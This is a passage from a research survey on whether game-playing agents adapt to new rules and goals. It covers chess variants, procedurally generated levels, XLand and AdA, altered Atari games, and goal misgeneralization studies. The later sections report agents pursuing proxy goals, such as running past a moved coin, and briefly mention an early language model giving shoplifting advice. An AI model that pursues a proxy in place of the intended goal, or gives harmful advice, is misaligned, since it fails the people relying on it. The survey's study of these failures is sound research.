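The network's strategy was strongest in puzzles, which usually have only one good move. It fully solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. But on the boards crowded with knights and rooks, it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time, the same rate as a random player choosing among 50 legal moves.

The researchers tested the network on full games in tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish, numbered 0 to 4. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because Black's aim there isn't checkmate, so they used a related program, Fairy-Stockfish, for that variant. The network also played people and programs on Lichess.

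| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Place in tournament of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |

The network's Lichess ratings suggest it is as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess, but its tournament score was much lower in Chess960. Lichess rates each variant separately, and the network faced a different mix of opponents in each. At the fastest speed, people played 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the ordinary games. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorized openings, so a shuffled start hurts them too. Stockfish searches for a move in both games, so the tournament better measures how much skill the network lost.

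In Chess960, the network still favored some first moves that are common in ordinary chess. Across about 960 starting positions, it opened 695 times with d2–d4 or c2–c4. Stockfish did so 267 times and used a wider range of openings.

The network matched Stockfish's first choice in about 23% of starting positions. It would have matched about 12% of the time if it had played each first move just as often but ignored how the pieces were arranged, so it did adapt somewhat. Its move was among Stockfish's top ten in 84–88% of cases, but this is weak evidence of adaptation. Only 12 of the 20 or so legal first moves are common choices for either program, and a random choice among those 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

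### Did the network pursue Horde's new goal?

Horde starts from the following position, with White's pieces in capitals.

```
r n b q k b n r
p p p p p p p p
. . . . . . . .
. P P . . P P .
P P P P P P P P
P P P P P P P P
P P P P P P P P
P P P P P P P P
```

According to Lichess' *Horde* page, White has no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pawns, including any that have been promoted. White wins by checkmating Black's king, as in standard chess. White's pawns on the first row may move two squares. Horde therefore combines a new starting position with a small change to the legal moves and a new goal for Black only.

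Nobody told the network about this goal. Its only clue was that White had no king, a situation it had never encountered in training. The researchers interpret the network's captures as Black as adaptation to the new goal. But capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, because extra material helps a player force checkmate. With no White king to attack, an agent following its old strategy would also spend much of the game capturing pawns. The captures are therefore not evidence that the network pursued the new goal.

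The reported results don't support the interpretation either. The researchers report that the network won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and conclude that it played better with the new goal. But their table shows that its five opponents beat it 48, 48, 39, 41 and 29 times when it was Black. With a reported draw rate of 0%, those 205 losses leave 45 wins. The 76 appears to be the total for both colours (31 + 45), which also fits the tournament score of 15%, or 76 wins in 500 games.

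Even 45 wins against 31 says little about the goal, because Black has the easier side. In games between the five versions of Fairy-Stockfish, Black won 613 out of 1,000. A fairer test is to compare the network with the weakest of these versions against the same four opponents, with 200 games per colour:

| Player | Wins as White | Wins as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 0 | 11 | 54 |
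| Chess network | 20 | 24 |

The network won more games than level 0 when it played White, whose goal was still checkmate, but fewer than half as many when it played Black. This suggests that it had particular trouble playing the side with the new goal, although it may simply have been bad at breaking through a wall of pawns.

Antichess would be a better test of the network's goal, because an agent trying to lose its pieces would often choose different moves from one still playing ordinary chess and trying to keep them. The study didn't include Antichess, and if it had, the network would still have needed some way to learn about the new goal.

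### What the network has learned about chess

The study is evidence that the network learned how chess pieces move in a way that applies to boards unlike those in its training. It is weaker evidence that the network learned general principles of good play, since its strategy carried over partly to Chess960 and poorly to Horde. The results don't show that the network understands the goal of the game.

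Legal play and good judgement can also diverge in the opposite direction. In ordinary chess, a player in check must deal with the attack immediately. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained networks to predict the next move in chess games but removed the training signal whenever the player to move was in check. The networks still received those moves as input but were not trained to predict them.

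A 64-million-parameter network trained this way gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a network with full training. But it was nearly as good at choosing among the legal replies. In positions with at least two legal replies, the one it gave the highest probability was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% after full training and 30% by chance. The network had learned much of what makes a reply good without learning that it had to respond to the check.

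The network learned the missing rule quickly once the training signal returned. A third of the probability had moved away from moves that ignored the check after less than 1% of the data an untrained network would have needed to learn to answer check reliably. The ranking of legal replies stayed the same. Marosi and Antal also tested an artificial rule that scrambled the correct answers. This rule was as hard as the real one for an untrained network to learn, but the partly trained networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it, so their knowledge of chess helped them learn the real rule in particular.

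A smaller experiment tested whether training on one kind of check helps with another. A player can block many checks by placing a piece in between, but not a check from a knight. Marosi and Antal took a network trained on games without any checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions with a knight check, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Both cases follow from the rule that the king may not remain under attack, but the network had learned only how to respond to one kind of attack.

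## Does training on many generated environments prepare an agent for new rules?

Training on enough generated levels teaches an agent to play new levels of the same game. This doesn't show that the agent can handle new rules, because every level has the same rules. A few projects have therefore varied the goals or rules during training as well. Others have taken agents trained on a single video game and altered the game.

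### How many levels an agent needs

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on arcade games from the General Video Game AI framework. Each game has five human-designed levels, and the researchers wrote generators that produce more, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. In one game, Zelda, the player has to take a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies, and can kill them for extra points.

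The table shows average Zelda scores after 60 million steps of training. In the "adjusted" version, the difficulty starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss.

| Training levels | Human-designed level 0 | Human-designed level 4 | Hardest generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0–3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, hardest setting | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
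| Generated, adjusted difficulty | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| None (random player) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained only on level 0 nearly mastered it but scored worse than a random player on three of the other four human-designed levels. Training on generated levels prevented this kind of memorization, but the agents did best on levels from the generator they had trained with. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, the agent trained with adjusted difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. The difference was much smaller in Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, where an agent trained at the hardest setting reached 63% of the maximum score on generated levels and 45–76% on human-designed ones.

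In replays of Zelda, the agent reliably killed or avoided enemies but only sometimes took the key and left. Justesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mazes were too difficult or the agent wasn't trying to reach the door.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels an agent needs. They designed CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn reward. The researchers trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of different sizes, then tested them on new levels without further training. These are the results for the deeper of their two main networks:

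| Number of training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The number of generated environments an agent needs to train on depends on the game. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't disappear until they trained on about 128,000.

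Procgen extends this test to 16 arcade-style games, including CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on training levels. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* page, they need 500 to 1,000 before they generalize at all. In many games, agents trained on more levels also did better on the training levels themselves, probably because the easier levels taught skills that helped with harder ones.

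In another experiment, agents always met the levels in the same order and had to complete each one to reach the next. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Standard training on Atari games is similar, since the agent sees nearly the same situations every time it plays.

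### When a small gap means little

Kirk and colleagues warned that a small gap can also mean that the agent plays badly everywhere. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compared agents with a player that chose random actions on the same levels. Keshari trained the agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended number.

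On new levels of Heist, the agents scored 2.88 on average and the random player scored 3.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random score, but didn't improve their play on new levels.

The way a test chooses an agent's actions can also hide the agent's skill. At each step, the program can either sample an action from the network's probabilities or always take the most likely one. On new levels of Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely actions, while random play scored 1.17. One possible reason is that an agent without randomness keeps repeating the same failed attempt.

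All of these experiments test level shifts, not rule shifts, so they can't show what an agent would do if a gem became deadly or the door stopped being the exit. More levels also don't necessarily make the agent's goal clearer. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so even unlimited levels can't teach an agent whether to look for the coin or run to the right. The next section describes what happened when researchers moved the coin.

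### XLand's written goals

DeepMind's XLand varies the goal as well as the map (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). In this simulated 3D world, up to three players move around and carry objects. A program generates the terrain and places coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs on it. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

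Goals consist of predicates, which are simple statements about the current state of the world, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal can offer several options, each of which requires one or more predicates to be true:

```
   hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)
or near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent)
     and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)
```

If φᵢⱼ is 1 when predicate j of option i is true and 0 when it is false, the reward at each step is

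r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ.

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. A game has 900 steps and lasts two minutes, so a player who satisfies the goal for the last 30 seconds earns 225 points.

Suppose the agent carries the purple sphere to the yellow one and starts earning a point per step. Then the opponent uses a gadget to remove the purple sphere, and the points stop. The agent could wait three seconds and fetch it again from the sphere's starting position. But if the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere, the agent can stay where it is and turn to look at the opponent, which completes the other option.

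The agent receives its own goal, an image of what is in front of it, and information about any object it is holding. It doesn't see its reward or the other players' goals. One part of its network predicts which of the goal's predicates are currently true. Another estimates how much reward each option would bring and focuses on an option that looks better than the goal as a whole. Because the agent receives its goal as input, it can find out about a goal shift before it acts, unlike the Hex networks.

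Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Their agent trained on about 700,000 games, fewer than one in 10³¹ of them, so it can't have memorized a separate response to each goal. During training, the system adjusted the tasks it generated to how well the agents were doing. This worked much better than drawing tasks uniformly at random.

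XLand measures the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one gives a reward and the other doesn't. "See the opponent" and "don't see the opponent" are therefore at the maximum distance of 1, whereas Hex and Misère Hex would probably be close together if compared by their Ludii concepts. Negated predicates are an ordinary part of XLand's goals, so a reversed goal is less unusual for its agents than the misère rule was for networks that had only played ordinary Hex.

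### How well XLand's agent did

The main test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. There were also 42 hand-written tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. None of the 42 appeared in training, and many were out-of-distribution or extremely unlikely to come up in the generated tests.

The agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve. This is a weak standard, because satisfying the goal for a single step is enough. In hide-and-seek, for example, the hider earns a point whenever the seeker can't see them, so a hider who starts behind a wall can score by doing nothing. The agent also had plenty of room to improve, since another 100 million steps of training on one new task, which took about 30 minutes, could raise its score dramatically.

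The agent's behaviour is better evidence that it pursued the new goals. When it didn't know how to satisfy a goal, it often tried things out until it recognized that it had succeeded. An agent still pursuing an old goal would have had no reason to stop then. In such cases, the agent seems to have had the right goal but limited skill at reaching it.

XLand's physics are the same in every task, so its results are evidence only about changes in goals. The agent never had to work out what its actions did under changed rules.

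### AdA's hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent. AdA's world adds production rules, which turn certain objects into others when they meet. The agent may have to discover these rules. It gets several attempts at each task, and the world resets after each attempt. The network's weights stay fixed, but the agent remembers its earlier attempts.

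For example, suppose the goal is to hold a black pyramid, but there isn't one in the room. The agent can see a purple sphere, a yellow cube and a yellow slab. One hidden rule turns the sphere and the cube into a black pyramid when they touch, and another makes the sphere and the slab disappear when they touch. On its first attempt, the agent might bring the sphere to the slab and lose both, which makes the goal impossible until the next reset. On its second attempt, it should try the cube. From the third attempt onwards, it should bring the sphere and the cube together right away. An agent that keeps trying objects at random may sometimes succeed, but it won't get steadily better.

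The researchers compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA hadn't trained on. Both improved with more attempts on most of the tasks, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the people, especially over the first few attempts. To compare the speed of improvement, the researchers also divided each group's scores by that group's maximum. This removes differences in overall skill, so the result doesn't mean that AdA played as well as people. AdA had also spent its whole training in this kind of world, so it had already learned that touching objects together was worth trying.

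In 2023, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, working outside DeepMind, released XLand-MiniGrid, which applies the same idea to a simple two-dimensional grid. It includes millions of ready-made tasks with different goals and production rules, and it runs fast enough on graphics processors that researchers with much smaller budgets can train agents on them.

### Changing the rules of Atari games

Most Atari agents train on one game with one set of rules, so altered Atari games show what happens without any variety in training. Some early tests used modes that the original cartridges already contained. Farebrother and colleagues, whose work is described in the CoinRun paper by Cobbe and colleagues, trained agents in one mode, tested them in others, and found that standard methods for preventing overfitting helped. But some modes are harder than others, so a lower score doesn't show that an agent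 has learned the wrong thing.

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 new variations of 16 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so its software changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. One variation stops the paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, which removes this clue without making the ball harder to hit.

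A larger version of the software has 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used it to test agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, focusing on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and had no training on the altered one. The researchers also recruited people to play 15 of the games and analysed the results of 128 of these players. The table shows average scores on the original game and then on the altered one, for two of the agents and for people.

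| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's colour changed | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks don't move | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
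| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA did best among the agents that learned from images, but its score still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13 of the 15.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. Each person played the original game for at least 25 minutes and then the altered one for 15, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They also kept learning while they played the altered game, which the agents couldn't do. In Boxing and Pong, people played the original game so poorly that their scores had little room to fall. These differences don't explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

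### Why the Atari agents failed

These tests combine several kinds of change, so an average over all of them can't show how well agents handle new rules. The new colour in Boxing affects only the game's appearance, while the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man and the moved shields in Space Invaders are level shifts. The changes to Kangaroo, Frostbite and Seaquest are rule shifts, because they alter how the game responds as play continues.

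An agent that relies on a shortcut may still have the right goal, though Blüml and colleagues call such agents misaligned. In Pong, an agent that watches the opponent's paddle may still be trying to hit the ball. If it fails once the paddle stops moving because it has lost the clue it used to position itself, that is a failure of capability. With a random player's score subtracted, DQN's Pong score fell by 86% and IMPALA's by 10%, so the agents didn't all depend equally on this clue. In Boxing, both agents scored slightly less than a random player after the colour change, which suggests they were no longer playing well at all.

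In Kangaroo, the agent is more likely to have learned the wrong goal. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is trying to reach her baby, but she also scores points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize the monkeys. When the monkeys are removed, the agent can still score by collecting fruit or reaching the baby. A score near zero could mean that the agent learned only to pursue monkeys, but it could also mean that the agent lost skill.

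Agents can score higher after a rule change when their old behaviour still works, as in the shooting game Star Gunner. After the researchers made the flying enemies stand still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031. These two agents can therefore sometimes benefit from an easier game, although the score of PPO, another standard agent, dropped from 29,288 to 4,244.

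Giving agents a simpler view of the game helped with some changes. In Boxing, a PPO agent that received only a mask of the objects' positions scored 96 both before and after the colour change, while the version that learned from ordinary images fell from 99 to −1. But the agents with object-based inputs also did much worse in most games where the gameplay had changed.

### What kind of variety helps

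Variety in training seems most useful when it makes a misleading clue or goal stop working. More CoinRun levels don't do this, because the coin never moves. More games of Pong against the same opponent leave its paddle just as reliable a clue. XLand's goals change constantly, so an agent that ignores the written goal will often get no reward. KataGo's varied komi works similarly.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three things researchers can add to training: recorded play in the same environment, tasks under the same rules, and new sets of rules. By this classification, XLand mostly adds tasks, since its physics stay the same, while AdA's production rules come closer to adding new sets of rules.

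Kinetix (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. An agent trained on them could solve some human-designed puzzles it had never seen, and after fine-tuning it solved some that agents trained from scratch could not. The puzzles can look completely different and need different movements, but the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red shapes, and the physics never change. In this report's terms, these are all level shifts, so an agent that had memorized this one goal would do just as well as one that could learn new rules.

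The difficulty of the training tasks also matters. Adjusting the difficulty allowed Justesen and colleagues' agent to learn Frogs, which it never did when it trained only on the hardest levels. But in Boulderdash, an agent trained with the same method got stuck at a difficulty of about 0.2 and ended up worse than one trained only on the hardest levels.

It is less clear how many sets of rules an agent needs. The CoinRun and Procgen curves are plotted against the number of levels, and all the levels of a game share the same rules. If agents generalize across rules as they do across levels, they might need thousands of rule sets before they stop memorizing them individually, far more than the 39 board-game variants that Soemers and colleagues used. But the number may be different for rules, because one rule change can affect every position in a game.

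A small game with separate, countable rules would make this easier to study. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a game where the player drops objects into buckets according to a hidden rule. The researchers train agents on one rule at a time, on several together, or on several in sequence. They also compare two ways of describing the board to the agent, because an agent that chooses an object by its location may transfer its knowledge differently from one that chooses an object by its properties.

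### New rules or new combinations?

Like many of the generated board games, most of the held-out goals and rules in these studies are new combinations of familiar parts. XLand's test games use the same kinds of predicate as its training games, and goals in the main test set have at most three options, each with at most three predicates. Choosing any three of 200 predicates gives about 1.3 million combinations, so a huge number of games can come from a limited variety of ideas. The hand-written tasks are more unusual, but their goals are also made of predicates.

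Even so, an agent needs more than memorization to succeed on new combinations. If it has learned "hold the purple sphere" and "stay near the opponent" separately, it still has to work out how to do both at once. Stooke and colleagues' agent could play capture the flag, which requires several such skills, without having trained on it.

A stricter test would hold out a whole kind of predicate or production rule, so that the agent never practised with it in any combination. For example, XLand's reward depends only on the current state of the world, so its goals can't require a player to hold a sphere first and a cube afterwards. An agent could train on all 10³⁷ games without needing to track whether it had completed the first half of such a goal. If tested on one, it would also need some way to learn what the goal meant, since its input has no symbol for "first" or "afterwards".

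## Does an agent keep its goal when the environment changes, or a proxy for it?

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The test changed only where the coin was, and collecting it earned the same reward as before. Because running right had always led to the coin in training, the agents had learned to run right, a proxy for the goal of reaching the coin.

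The researchers trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. The variety in the original 100,000 levels had not had this effect.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

An agent can also miss the coin because it has stopped playing well. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ, the sequence of states and actions in one play-through. Either the player is heading for some goal, or it is a "device", a fixed table that links what it senses to an action. The probability of the path under each explanation is

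p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d,

where η is how plausible each candidate is before anyone watches the player. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

They calculated both probabilities for a 20×20 grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. A device in this grid sensed only the kind of square in front of it. Scripts that imitated each kind of behaviour, not trained networks, produced the paths. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

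| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the player has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Reaches the goal in a new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old place | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The last two players both miss the goal. One takes a path to the old place, which a goal explains about 8 million (e^15.9) times better than a device does. The other wanders, which a device explains slightly better than a goal does. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge the agents' goals from their behavior.

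The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, also requires the agent to be capable of pursuing the intended goal, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would get it to do so. Suppose a CoinRun level has the coin to the left of the start, and the agent has never learned to run left. If it runs right and would need long training to do anything else, this is a failure of capability under this definition, even though the agent may look as purposeful as ever.

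### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger step by step. As the region grew, the agents found cheese in the rest of the maze more often, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This was probably because going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so the proxy worked almost as well as looking for the cheese itself.

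In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, but the agent could not have learned which from the training levels.

The third task had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting keys earned nothing. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the play-through trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

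Collecting keys and opening chests were different goals even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because chances to do so came up more often than rewards. More generally, they expect agents to learn proxies that occur more often than the reward or depend on simpler features.

### Other agents with correct rewards

Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have collected coins only by accident. The original agents did slightly better than they would have by accident alone, which suggests that seeing the coin had some influence on them. In the replication, training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins everywhere else.

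One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing them for each wrong one. During training, another player often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a player that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe that it was losing points, and did far worse than random play. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a failure of capability.

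An agent's own actions can also change its environment. In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always improved its results. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

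The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, an early language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asked for each value before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

Shah and colleagues designed several of these tasks to produce the failure, so the tasks can't show how common it is, only that it can happen when every reward or example in training is correct. This makes it different from cases where the designer rewards the wrong thing. The researchers are unsure which kind of failure it was when an early OpenAI model gave advice on shoplifting, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred helpful answers to harmless ones.

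### Why training leaves the goal open

A corridor of five squares is enough to show the problem. A is the agent and C is the coin.

```
Training:   A  .  .  .  C
Test:       .  C  A  .  .
```

Suppose one reward function gives a point for reaching the coin and another gives a point for reaching the right-hand end. If the coin is always at the end in training, the two functions give the same reward after every possible move, so training with either one from the same random starting weights would produce exactly the same network. In the test, the agent has to go left to earn the first reward and right to earn the second. Which way it goes depends on the starting weights and on the kinds of solution that the network and training method tend to produce, not on which reward the designer had in mind.

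Two reward functions can also disagree about how good each option is and still lead to the same choices. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns how Alice books flights by looking for a scoring formula that reproduces her past choices. Alice's own score for a flight is

−price − 5 × stops − 3 if it flies at night.

The assistant happens to find

+price − 5 × stops + 2 if it flies at night.

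The first two lists below are the training data, and the third is a new choice added for illustration.

| List | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 7 | 0 | yes | **−10** | **9** |
| | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 8 | 0 | yes | **−11** | **10** |
| | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
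| New | 4 | 0 | no | **−4** | 4 |
| | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | **10** |

Both formulas select the non-stop flight in each training list. When both flights are non-stop, the assistant picks the expensive night flight, which Alice likes least.

Sometimes the training data contain the missing information, but too little of it to matter. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but no points. When training play-throughs lasted only 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so an agent that always preferred shields did almost as well as one that collected them only when it needed protection. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step play-throughs had also practised after the monsters were gone, and it didn't make this mistake.

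### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this situation mathematically. Suppose the best possible reward in a maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training never finds the exact best agent, so it may stop at this one. The researchers prove more generally that if the share of levels where the goal and the proxy lead to different behavior is no larger than the training's margin of error, an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can count as a success.

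Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. The regret of an agent π on level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all possible agents π′. Training then looks for the agent that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of the average of G(π; θ), with levels θ drawn from Λ.

Here an adversary, a program that tries to maximize the agent's regret, picks the mix of levels Λ. Against the agent that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average loss would rise from 0.001 to as much as 1.

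An agent that comes within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of levels. This is because the agent sees the whole level, so in principle one agent could play every level perfectly and have no regret on any of them. An agent within ε of that result has a regret of at most ε on each level.

Choosing levels by regret also works better than choosing those with the lowest scores. An adversary that looked for low scores could fill training with mazes where walls block off the cheese. No agent can score higher in those mazes, so their regret is zero.

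In practice, the adversary maintains a collection of difficult levels through a loop:

1. Generate new levels from the ordinary training mix and estimate the agent's regret on them.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret.
3. Train the agent on levels from the collection and update their regret estimates.
4. Make small random changes to those levels and keep the results that have high regret.

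A method called prioritized level replay uses the first three steps, and ACCEL adds the fourth. The program estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average reward on a level from the highest reward it has earned there. The researchers also tested an ideal version that solved the maze to calculate the best possible reward exactly.

The experiments used three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agent learned the goal only when enough levels separated it from the proxy: about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goal from the proxy.

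ACCEL did worse when it had to estimate the best possible reward, and in keys and chests it did worse than ordinary training. If a level has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one, the estimate treats one chest as the best possible result. The agent then seems to have no regret, so the adversary may discard a level that it should keep.

The adversary must also be able to find or create the right levels, and the reward on them has to be correct. When no training level separated the goal from the proxy, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could produce levels that did. An adversary that could vary only the starting position in Hex, for example, would never prepare a network for Misère Hex, because completing a chain wins Hex from every starting position. It would also need to vary the winning condition.

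### A goal or a collection of habits?

The CoinRun agent may have no goal, since a habit of pressing right and jumping at obstacles would produce the same behaviour. The comparison with devices doesn't settle this, because its result depends on which devices it allows. The devices in the grid sensed only the square in front of them. A device that also sensed its position could reproduce the path perfectly, using a table that gives the next step towards the old goal from every square.

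Shah and colleagues accept part of this objection. They define a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour accomplishes well, whether or not the network represents it or wants it. Attributing a goal to the agent is still useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations better than a list of habits does. The maze agents are a stronger case for this than CoinRun, because no fixed sequence of moves would reach the corner in every maze.

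Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent was heading for by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it wasn't trying to get to the wall. Since the agent had no destination where it would stop, this result fits a habit of running right at least as well as it fits a goal.

The critic is the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the agent went through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses moves had learned to go right, so it is hard to say that such a network has one goal.

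Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether maze agents make consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for 276 different pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

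1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs the researchers had not used to calculate them, while guessing would be right about half the time. An agent with unrelated habits might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores could describe. But a simple attraction to crosses would also produce consistent choices, so the result doesn't show that the agents represent a goal or plan how to reach it.

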